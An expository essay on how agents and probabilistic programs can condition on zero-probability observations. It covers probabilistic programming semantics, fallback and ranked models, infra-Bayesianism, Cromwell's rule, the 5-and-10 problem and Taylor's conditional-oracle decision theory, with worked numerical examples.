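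Jacobs argues that the right answer is 1.7 metres because, by analogy with discrete programs, the program conditions on the event "the coin landed tails, or the measurement was exactly 2.0". A measurement of exactly 2.0 has probability zero, so this event has probability 1/2, and the ratio formula gives heads probability zero. That is correct for this event, but it would be strange for anyone to learn only that it occurred. A person looking at the instrument would see either a blank screen or a number, and either would reveal how the coin landed. The mean height should be 1.70 metres after a blank screen and 1.99 metres after a reading of 2.0.

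In his second example, the program draws a height as before and a weight with mean 70 kilograms and standard deviation 30. After heads it observes a height of 2.0 metres, and after tails it observes a weight of 90 kilograms with a standard error of 5. The densities of these observations are 0.658 per metre and 0.0106 per kilogram, so the software gives heads probability 0.98. If the height is in centimetres, the probability falls to 0.38.

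A third example uses two sound levels on a logarithmic scale, x and y, which have normal priors with means 10 and 15 and standard deviations of 5. The program conditions on x = y, and the posterior mean of x is 12.5. If the user instead writes the program in terms of the energies, exp(x) and exp(y), the posterior mean of x is 0. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox arises again here because a fixed margin between energies allows a much larger difference in sound level when the levels are low than when they are high.

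The software can also go wrong when the observation has positive probability. In an example from Saad, a fair coin determines whether Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 or is itself 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observing Z = 1 has probability 1/4, all of it from the second case, so the second case should then have probability 1. But the software compares a density of 1 in the first case with a probability of 1/2 in the second, and gives the second case a probability of only 1/3.

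Jacobs doesn't think these failures invalidate existing work, since users can avoid writing such programs. Stan doesn't let a program branch on a random choice in this way, which excludes the examples with coins but not the one with sound levels.

### Intervals of infinitesimal width

Jacobs's solution is to have the user give an observe statement an interval instead of a point. The statement then multiplies the weight by the probability of the interval. For an exact observation, the user gives the interval a width of wε, where w is an ordinary number with units and ε is an infinitesimal.

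The computer stores each weight as rεⁿ, where ε is infinitesimal. To multiply two weights, it multiplies the values of r and adds the exponents of ε. To add two weights with the same exponent, it adds the values of r. If the exponents differ, it keeps only the weight with the lower exponent, since the other is infinitely smaller. An infinitesimal interval of width wε has probability wε times the density at its centre. The powers of ε cancel in the final average, and Jacobs proves that the result equals the limit of the averages for ordinary intervals as they shrink.

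In the program with one measurement, tails has weight 1 and heads has weight 0.658wε, so only tails counts and the mean is 1.7 metres whatever units the program uses. For the sound levels, an interval of width ε around x corresponds to an interval of width exp(x)ε around exp(x). A user who converts the interval along with the variable gets 12.5 both times.

If the height and weight intervals are 1ε centimetres and 1ε kilograms wide, heads has probability 0.38. Converting height to metres doesn't change this, because the height interval is then written as 0.01ε metres. But if the user makes the height interval 1ε millimetres wide, the probability of heads falls to 0.06. Jacobs accepts this. He considers the relative widths an essential part of the program and thinks that leaving them out caused the trouble.

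Saad objects that the widths are arbitrary constants that don't come from the statistical model. He also shows that no single measured variable could produce the events in this program. For example, "heads and a height of 2, or tails and a weight of 90" overlaps with "heads and a height of 1, or tails and a weight of 90" without being the same event, whereas two level sets of one variable are either identical or disjoint. The agent therefore has no partition to condition on, and no way to check that its posteriors average to its prior.

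Saad also objects that limits taken separately for each event don't form a probability distribution, but this is less serious. For example, the probability that a bus took exactly 2 minutes is zero given any interval around 2, so its limit is zero, even though the agent observed 2 minutes. He points out that taking the limit of the distributions as a whole avoids this, since it requires only that the averages of bounded continuous functions converge. Johann Pfanzagl proved in 1979 that, for a fixed measured variable, such limits give a disintegration at almost every reading.

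The widths are not always arbitrary. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to decide whether to measure height or weight, and lights a lamp if the height rounds to 200 centimetres or the weight rounds to 90 kilograms. The machine's rounding then sets the ratio of the widths at one centimetre to one kilogram, and an agent that sees the lamp lit should give heads probability 0.38. Jacobs's notation describes such a machine well. A user who can't say what the widths refer to has not fully specified what was observed.

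### One observation for each run

Saad proposes that every run of a program end by returning its observable data as a list of numbers, and that the user then fix the value of that list once. Because the list is a single variable, the program's posterior can be its disintegration. In the example with one height measurement, the program returns the measurement after heads and an empty list after tails. Observing 2.0 gives a mean height of 1.99 metres, and observing an empty list gives 1.70, as a person looking at the screen would conclude.

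This rule also shows when units should matter. Suppose the machine displays a height or a weight as a number with no label or unit, and the screen shows 90. If the machine records heights in centimetres, a height of 90 is possible but unlikely, and the probability that the number is a weight is 0.82. If it records heights in metres, the number is almost certainly a weight. The posterior changes with the units because they affect what appears on the screen. The units make no difference if the screen also shows the word "weight".

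Saad's rule compares runs using the density formula for level sets, with its Jacobian factor, but counts only the runs that could have produced the observed list with the fewest continuous degrees of freedom. In the example with Z = 1, this gives probability 1 to the second case, because the observation is discrete in that case.

Saad offers a mathematical foundation, not a working language, and he knows of no existing language that supports it in full generality. One difficulty is finding outcomes that match the observation exactly. This is easy if the data are among the values that the program drew, but can be hard if they are a complicated function of those values. A user who wants to condition on X = Y must also decide whether the program returns the difference or the ratio. According to Jacobs, the language Hakaru already works this way. It accepts one condition of the form f(x, y) =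 0 at the end of a program, and the answer can change if the user replaces f with another function that is zero at the same points.

Users of other systems often add a little artificial noise instead. To condition on X² = 4, for instance, they treat 4 as a measurement of X² with a standard error of 0.001. Saad objects that this changes the model. It also brings back the choice of variable, since a user who wants to condition on X = Y must add the noise to either X − Y or X/Y.

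### Exact conditioning

In *Compositional Semantics for Probabilistic Programs with Exact Conditioning*, Stein and Staton (2021) designed a small language in which a user can state directly that two expressions are equal. They write this condition as =:= to distinguish it from the usual equality test, ==. If x is a standard normal variable, the condition x =:= 40 sets x to 40. If the program instead rejected every run that failed the test x == 40, it would reject all of them.

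The language allows normal variables, sums, and multiplication by constants. The computer applies a condition s =:= t by conditioning on s − t being 0, using the standard formula for jointly normal variables. If the difference cannot be 0, the program fails. If X and Y are independent standard normals, the condition X =:= Y makes them the same normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so X + Y has variance 2.

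Stein and Staton prove that after the condition X =:= Y in this language, a programmer can replace X with Y anywhere. They also prove that a programmer can reorder lines as long as no line uses a value before the program has created it. Their 2023 paper uses these rules to transform a program for a random walk with several exact observations. The original program generates the whole walk and then imposes the observations. The transformed program sets each observed position to its known value and weights the run by the density of the step that led there, which Stan can do.

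The language gives a single answer for X = Y because it cannot express the alternatives. It allows only sums and constant multiples, so any single expression that is zero exactly when X = Y must be a constant multiple of X − Y. The constant changes the density equally everywhere and cancels. Users can't write the ratio Y/X because the language can't divide one variable by another. A user who models sound levels as normal variables has therefore decided to compare levels rather than energies. The language can't check whether that decision is right, though it may well be.

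### Machine-learning methods that use the restricted density

Some methods in machine learning condition on an exact nonlinear relation and then look for the most probable outcome, called the mode. Da Costa and colleagues warn that several of them find the peak of the restricted density, which omits the Jacobian factor, when their users want the peak of the disintegration. They name three:

- Chen and colleagues (2024) draw samples from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, given nonlinear observations without noise.
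- Cinquin and colleagues (2024) approximate the posterior of a neural network's weights, using a prior over functions that they restrict to those the network can represent.
- Tronarp and colleagues (2021) estimate the solution of a differential equation by treating the equation as an exact observation.

In the first case, Da Costa and colleagues add that the samples might follow the restricted distribution instead of the conditional one, or follow neither.

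Da Costa and colleagues trace the confusion to "folklore" and cite a well-known textbook by Christopher Bishop. Bishop derives the von Mises distribution on the circle by conditioning a two-dimensional Gaussian on the unit circle. Da Costa and colleagues object that this is a restriction, not a conditional distribution. Their criticism is too strong for this example. If the agent has measured the distance from the centre, the gradient of that distance has the same length everywhere on the circle, so the restricted density and the disintegration agree. Bishop's description is incomplete because it doesn't name the variable being conditioned on, but the most natural choice gives his answer.

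How much harm a restricted density does also depends on what the user takes from it. In a toy version of a differential equation, the rate of change must equal the square of the state. Before the equation is imposed, the state and the rate are independent and normal, with means 1 and 0 and standard deviation 1. The observation is that the rate minus the square of the state is 0. The restricted density peaks where the state is 0.59. The disintegration's density per unit of length along the curve peaks where the state is 0.23, so the restricted density seems to have a large error.

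But a user who cares about the state would probably measure density per unit of state rather than per unit of length along a curve in the plane of states and rates. Measured that way, the disintegration also peaks at 0.59. The restricted density gives an acceptable point estimate here, but its probabilities are not acceptable. It gives probability 0.56 to the state being above 1/2, whereas the disintegration gives 0.44.

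## What if the observation lies outside everything the model allowed?

Suppose an agent's model allows a sensor to show only readings between 0 and 1, and the sensor shows 1.2. Unlike an agent that learns X = Y, this agent knows which variable it has measured, but it still can't update by dividing densities. Every hypothesis about the hidden state assigns density zero to a reading of 1.2, so the division gives 0/0. Recording the reading's square or logarithm instead leaves the densities at zero. Rounding doesn't help either, because the whole interval from 1.15 to 1.25 has probability zero.

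The conditions that narrowed down the posterior for an ordinary exact reading also fail here. Readings above 1 have total probability zero, so a disintegration may give all of them arbitrary posteriors. Continuity selects a posterior only inside the support, and a bad choice outside it doesn't expose the model to a Dutch book. Trésor and Lukashchuk's entropy rule needs distributions that are close to the observed event and have finite relative entropy with respect to the prior, but any distribution with finite relative entropy puts all its probability on readings between 0 and 1, at least 0.2 away from the observed one.

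*Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (Makinson, 2011) compares the problem with belief change in logic, where an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences. Expansion adds a new sentence and everything that then follows. Revision first removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent. If an agent believes that readings never exceed 1 and expands its beliefs with "the reading is 1.2", its beliefs become contradictory, and every sentence follows from them. The ratio formula resembles expansion because an event with probability 1 keeps probability 1 whatever the agent conditions on. An agent that sees 1.2 needs to revise its beliefs, but its distribution contains no information about which ones to give up.

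### A fallback with a small weight

The simplest remedy is to put that information into the prior. Suppose the agent gives 99.9% of its probability to the uniform model and 0.1% to a fallback, a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. A reading of 0.7 has density 1 under the uniform model and 0.198 under the fallback, so the fallback's new probability is

(0.001 × 0.198) / (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.198),

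or about 0.02%. A reading of 1.2 has density 0 under the uniform model and 0.188 under the fallback. The first term in the denominator disappears, and the fallback's probability rises from 0.1% to 100%.

Any positive weight would have given the same result. Suppose the agent sees 1,000 readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 before it sees 1.2. Each one makes the fallback about five times less probable relative to the uniform model, so the fallback's weight falls below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. The reading of 1.2 still raises it to 100%. Software can round this weight to zero, however, because the usual 64-bit floating-point format has no positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The stored weight would become zero after about 455 readings, and 1.2 would again lead to 0/0. A program can avoid this by storing the logarithm of the weight.

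The fallback also determines what the agent expects next. Before it saw 1.2, the agent gave probability 0.999 to the next reading falling between 0 and 1. Afterwards it gives this only 0.20, which seems an overreaction to one odd reading in a thousand. The agent would do better with a fallback that applies to each reading separately, giving each a 0.1% chance of coming from the normal distribution, perhaps because of a transmission fault. It would then conclude that 1.2 was a fault and still give probability 0.999 to the next reading being free of faults. An agent unsure which kind of failure to expect can include both in its prior, and the thousand earlier readings will then strongly favour the isolated fault.

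### Priors that never give zero

A fallback is necessary because a hypothesis with prior probability 0 or 1 keeps that probability whatever the evidence. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (Basieva, Pothos and colleagues, 2017) calls this constraint Cromwell's rule.

Basieva and colleagues propose using the probability theory of quantum mechanics, in which a probability can rise from zero. They use it to model people in their experiments whose beliefs moved from zero or very small priors to substantial posteriors. A photon shows how such a rise can happen. If it is vertically polarized, it has zero probability of passing a horizontal filter. But if it first passes a filter set at 45 degrees, which happens half the time, its probability of passing the horizontal one rises to 1/2. The evidence in this example, that the photon passed the 45-degree filter,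 had probability 1/2. Earman points out in *Believing the Unbelievable* that the quantum updating rule, like Bayes' rule, divides by the probability of the evidence, so it too fails when that probability is zero.

The broadest prior in common use in the theory of AI is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It gives each string of bits the probability that a computer's output will begin with that string if the computer runs a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. A program of k bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ, so strings with short programs get more probability. Every finite string gets some, because at least one program prints it. An agent that uses this prior and receives its observations as bits will therefore never see a finite record that it gave probability zero, and the prior's support contains every infinite sequence.

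This guarantee depends on discrete observations. The observation "1.2" is a finite string, but an exact real number needs infinitely many digits, and all but countably many infinite strings have probability zero. Also, no program can compute the universal prior, and an approximation that leaves out some programs may again assign zero probability to some observations.

Giving every observation a positive probability also doesn't mean that any of the agent's hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent can work only with hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself, so in effect it gives probability 1 to the world being that simple. Kosoy calls this a dogmatic belief, and it is false in any world that contains the agent or other agents as complex as it is. Even if the agent never has to divide zero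 by zero when it updates, its predictions aren't guaranteed to become accurate.

### Ranked fallback models

An agent can also keep its fallbacks separate from its main model and use them only when the main model gives an observation probability zero. One way is to rank the fallbacks and use the first one that gives the observation a positive probability. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives an example with a coin. The agent's main model gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each. Its first fallback is that the coin landed on an edge, with probability 7/8 for a thick edge and 1/8 for a worn, thin one. Its last fallback is that the coin landed on one of two marked spots, each with probability 1/2. If the agent learns that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the thick edge, it uses the first fallback, where only the thin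 edge is still possible, and becomes certain that the coin landed there.

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule that chooses a fallback model partly by how well it predicted the news. The agent has a set of candidate models, a weight for each, and a threshold between 0 and 1. It starts by using only the model with the greatest weight. If that model assigned the news a probability above the threshold, the agent updates the model with the ratio formula. Otherwise, it rejects the model, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the news, and picks the one with the highest product. It then updates this new model on the same news. With a threshold of zero, the agent changes models only when its current model assigned the news probability zero.

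Dominiak and colleagues apply this rule to the coin, with weights of 1/2 for the main model, 1/3 for the edge model and 1/6 for the marked-sp
spots model. If the agent learns only that the coin didn't land on a face, the rule selects the edge model, whose product is 1/3, compared with 1/6 for the marked spots model. If the agent also learns that the coin missed the thick edge, the edge model's product falls to 1/3 × 1/8, or 1/24, and the rule selects the marked spots model. An ordinary Bayesian would instead average the candidates using the same weights.

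| What the agent learns | Thin edge: ranked list | Thin edge: Ortoleva's rule | Thin edge: average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a face | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not a face or the thick edge | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |

Ruling out the thick edge should make the thin edge more probable, since that removes a competitor, but under Ortoleva's rule its probability falls from 1/8 to 0. This drop violates the multiplication rule, which ranked lists satisfy. However, ranked lists, unlike Ortoleva's rule, don't account for how badly the edge model predicted the observation. Averaging avoids both problems, but the agent must include every candidate in its working probabilities from the start.

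Ortoleva (2010), the working paper behind the article, defends using one model at a time as realistic. An investor, for example, may not have time to estimate every economic model she can think of, and may look for a new one only after a crash. The paper also shows that the rule is equivalent to standard assumptions about preferences plus one condition on how her beliefs respond to news. If news A would make her certain of B, news B would make her certain of C, and news C would make her certain of A, then she must have the same beliefs after A as after C. The weights must also never produce a tie, because otherwise a uniform weight on all possible models would be compatible with any reaction to any news.

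The rule needs care with a continuous sensor, because the uniform model gives every exact reading probability zero. Even with a threshold of zero, the agent would reject that model after seeing 0.7 and have to replace it with one that gives positive probability to exactly 0.7. Rounding the readings solves this only if the threshold is low enough. On a display with two decimal places, the uniform model gives each reading a probability of about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 would make every reading unexpected.

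A positive threshold also exposes the agent to Dutch books, because the agent departs from the ratio formula after events with positive probability. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) shows that the losses are small if the agent rarely changes models this way. Suppose an agent changes models only after an event with probability 1%, and the change lowers its price for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins by 50 cents. A bookmaker who also makes a side bet on the event can guarantee a profit of half a cent.

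### Sets of distributions

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one. For example, an agent that watches an endless sequence of bits might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the others. It can represent this by the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the even-numbered bits being 0. Any single distribution would also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. The agent judges a plan by its lowest expected utility over the set, and it can have an ordinary prior over several hypotheses.

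The best plan for the worst case often hedges between the observations that might arrive. An agent that updated every distribution in the set separately would drop that hedge once an observation arrived. Kosoy and Appel's update prevents this by recording each distribution's probabilities for the outcomes that the observation allows, without rescaling them to total 1. It also records a constant for each distribution, the expected utility from the outcomes that the observation excluded.

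If every distribution in the set gave the observation probability zero, updating on it reduces all the probabilities to zero and leaves only the constants. The constants don't depend on what the agent does next, so every action has the same value. Rescaling the result gives 0/0. Infra-Bayesianism therefore has no special way to handle an observation that all its distributions rule out, but it allows hypotheses that rule out fewer observations.

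For the sensor, the agent could use the set of all distributions that put 99.9% probability on the uniform model and the other 0.1% anywhere. When the display shows 1.2, different members of the set give this reading probabilities from 0 to 0.001. The update then depends on a quantity called g, which *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to the theory, describes as how much the agent cares about what happens in regions that the evidence makes very unlikely or impossible. Let utilities run from 0 to 1. The agent rescales using the difference between the worst-case values of two bets. Both yield g if the display doesn't show 1.2. If it does, one yields 1 and the other yields 0.

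If g is 0, both bets are worth 0 in the worst case, a distribution that gives 1.2 no probability, so the factor is 0 and the update is undefined. If g is 1, the bets are worth 1 and 0.999, so the factor is 0.001 and the update is defined. The agent then values each action by the worst outcome compatible with a reading of 1.2. This is more cautious than the normal fallback, which supplied a complete distribution that the agent had little reason to believe. However, it leaves the agent without probabilities for the hidden state.

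### Is the relief only temporary?

Earman concludes that regular priors (those that give every possible event a positive probability), infinitesimals, conditional probabilities taken as basic, and uncertain learning help only temporarily. Regularity is lost with the first update because, as Hájek also argued, evidence rules out some possible events. An agent that starts with conditional probabilities given every possible event also loses some of them when it learns F, because it keeps only those whose conditions are compatible with F. In Earman's view, it must then choose a new set after every observation, with no rule for choosing.

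This argument has less force for an agent that learns only truths. If F and G are both true, the actual outcome belongs to both, so a regular prior gave "F and G" a positive probability. After learning F, the agent still gives G a positive probability and can condition on it. The only things it can no longer condition on are things it will never observe. But a regular prior helps only temporarily if the agent can become certain of something false. Hájek's agent, for example, became certain that a die had landed odd and then saw a four.

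Such an agent can avoid becoming certain. Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain learning lets an observation change the probabilities of a partition's cells to values short of 0 and 1, while the probabilities within each cell keep their proportions. If a glimpse of the die raises the probability of "odd" from 0.5 to 0.99, the four still has probability 0.01/3, or about 0.003, and a clearer look can raise it again. Earman compares always learning this way to making observations "by dim, flickering candle light". He accepts that agents should be able to learn uncertainly but thinks requiring them to is self-serving. The requirement seems reasonable for a machine, since sensors and memory fail. The agent still needs a regular prior, because Jeffrey's rule can't raise a cell's probability from zero without a conditional probability given that cell.

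Earman's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that advice to choose some set of conditional probabilities is empty, because many sets agree with the agent's ordinary probabilities but lead to different beliefs after a surprise. Fallback models and Ortoleva's weights have the same problem. Earman asks for a rule that extends the agent's new probabilities for some events to all the others, and for either a proof that the extension is unique or an argument that it is rational.

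He finds one case where the extension is unique. If a measurement establishes the exact quantum state of a system, such as the spin of several particles, that state fixes the probability of every other measurement, whatever the agent believed before. The same is true of a classical agent that learns exactly which outcome occurred, but a reading of 1.2 leaves much more undetermined.

Earman mentions minimal change as one principle for the remaining cases. *Inertial Updating* (2023) develops it into a rule under which the agent adopts the distribution closest to its prior among those that give the observed event probability 1. The agent chooses the measure of distance, and with a suitable measure the rule reproduces Ortoleva's. The measure then contains the information about what to believe after a surprise, and the agent still needs a source for that information.

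### A false belief with accurate predictions

Earman also notes that an agent using the standard rules can't converge on the truth if it gave the true hypothesis probability zero. Its predictions may still recover. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines an agent that assigns probability zero to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The evidence it sees is still possible under its model, unlike the reading of 1.2, because films can be fake and witnesses can lie. The agent can therefore keep updating in the usual way.

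Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of one in a million to a conspiracy that is faking the evidence. It thinks each new piece of evidence has a 99% chance of pointing to an assassination if the conspiracy exists, and a 1% chance otherwise.

| Pieces of evidence so far, all pointing to an assassination | Probability of a conspiracy | Probability that the next piece points the same way |
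|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

After five pieces of evidence, the agent predicts new evidence as well as someone who accepts the assassination and gives each piece a 99% chance of pointing to it, but it still assigns the assassination zero probability. If it then searches for the conspirators and never finds any, it may prefer a stranger explanation, such as a gunman who missed just as the president's head exploded from natural causes. Armstrong expects it to settle on a single miracle that left no other trace, and then have almost normal expectations about the future.

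The agent can recover only if one of its hypotheses makes predictions similar to those of the true one. The uniform model had no such hypothesis for a reading of 1.2. Recovery also takes time. An agent in charge of Kennedy's security that had ruled out a shooting would have sent the guards home before it happened.

Armstrong is interested in such agents because a designer might want an AI that answers questions while giving probability zero to anyone reading the answers, so that it doesn't choose answers for their effects on readers. The designer would want to change the AI's expectations about the future without distorting its beliefs about the past. Once somebody reads an answer, the AI is in the same position as the agent that denies the assassination, and Armstrong suggests resetting it.

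### Actions the agent is certain not to take

An agent can face the same problem without observing anything surprising, when it considers an action it is certain it won't take. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. If the agent gives an action probability zero, this expected utility is undefined.

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its world model gives probability 1 to its taking the $5, so the value it assigns to taking the $10 is arbitrary and might be $0. If it is $0, the agent takes the $5, which makes its world model correct, and it never sees evidence of its mistake.

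Causal decision theory always gives a defined answer, because it evaluates each action by supposing that something intervenes to make the agent take it. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor points out that in a deterministic world this intervention breaks a physical law, which might have consequences unrelated to the choice.

Taylor's own solution, conditional-oracle evidential decision theory (COEDT), uses the fact that the mistaken belief is extremely unstable. If the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, even one in a trillion, the expected value conditional on taking it is exactly $10. COEDT never requires the agent to take the $5.

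An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Without one, the agent would have to simulate a world containing itself, including its own simulation of that world, and so on forever. A conditional oracle answers questions about conditional probabilities, such as whether the probability of success given a certain action is above 70%. Its answers can be random, but they must be accurate even about programs that use the oracle. Accuracy isn't enough to solve the 5-and-10 problem, because any answer about a zero-probability action counts as accurate.

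So Taylor adds a condition based on "fully mixed" oracles, which give every possible combination of answers with positive probability. An agent that consults one takes each bill with positive probability, so accurate answers about that agent favour the $10. Taylor accepts an oracle only if one can build it from limits of such accurate answers as fully mixed oracles approach it. These answers all favour the $10, so their limits do too, and the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. She proves that such an oracle always exists.

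Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, connects this construction to hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that contains infinitesimals. A sequence of real numbers can represent a hyperreal, so a sequence of shrinking probabilities for the $5 can represent a single infinitesimal probability. Demski adds that infinitesimals alone don't solve decision problems, since they don't determine which infinitesimal probabilities the agent should use. Taylor's construction is one way to choose them.

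Demski also compares COEDT with exploration, in which an agent occasionally takes every action to see what happens. Exploration solves the 5-and-10 problem, but the agent sometimes takes the $5. Exploration would be disastrous if one of the actions were opening a door that might release a monster able to destroy the universe. A COEDT agent can take the $10 every time and leave the door shut, although it then never learns whether the door was safe.

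### When the limit contains irrational behaviour

In the 5-and-10 problem, every way of letting the probability shrink gives the same value for the $10, just as every shrinking interval gave the same update for a bus that took 2 minutes. In other decisions, as with X = Y, the answer depends on how the limit is taken.

A comment under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives an example with three possible payoffs. Taylor handles choices among several actions by splitting the agent into parts that each choose between two. Here a gatekeeper either ends the game with a payoff of 0 or passes control to a chooser, who picks a payoff of 1/2 or 1. The gatekeeper should pass and the chooser should pick 1. But under one sequence of oracles, the gatekeeper passes and the chooser picks 1/2, except with a small probability ε. The chooser picks 1 in all of these exceptions, but the gatekeeper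 ends the game in nine tenths of them. Conditional on picking 1, the chooser therefore expects a payoff of only 0.1, however small ε is, so it picks 1/2.

In the limit, the gatekeeper ends the game with probability zero. The possibility still works like a threat that keeps the chooser from picking the better payoff, even though carrying it out would never be rational. COEDT guarantees that a conditional expectation exists for each action, but not that the agent's other parts behave sensibly in the cases that determine that expectation. The comment's proposal to let the oracle choose among more than two actions at once would remove the split in this example, but the same difficulty can arise between separate agents that share a goal.

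Infra-Bayesianism has a related limit, which Kosoy describes on AXRP. Suppose an agent faces a transparent box and another box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the transparent box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent can treat a false prediction as impossible and plan accordingly, but this works only if its behaviour would expose the false prediction. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the transparent box empty, and the agent never gets to show what it would have done with a full one. The agent's worst case therefore includes an empty box whatever it plans to do. To avoid such cases, Kosoy requires that outcomes not depend on the agent's choices in situations that have probability zero.

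In the April blog post *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) raises the problem for any perfectly rational agent. Such an agent compares the expected utilities of two acts, conditional on doing each, and does the better one. But it then has zero probability of doing the worse one, so the expected utility conditional on that act, which it needs for the comparison, is undefined.

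Pruss has two doubts about the natural reply that real agents are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing badly. First, someone offered a doughnut or a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, and choosing the doughnut is surely still rational. Second, the reply makes it hard to interpret Good's theorem, which is usually taken to show that, under certain independence conditions, more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. The result is false for imperfect agents, who may misuse the information. Applying it requires an agent that is certain to maximize expected utility, and that certainty gives every worse choice probability zero.

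Pruss thinks one could probably extend the theorem to a limit of agents that approach perfection, though he would prefer not to need this. The limit would have to specify how the agents make mistakes. If they make them at random, independently of everything else, the expected utility of the torture in the limit is how bad a year of torture would be. If they choose torture only when it would save somebody's life, the expected utility conditional on choosing it includes the life saved, even when the actual choice is only between torture and a doughnut.
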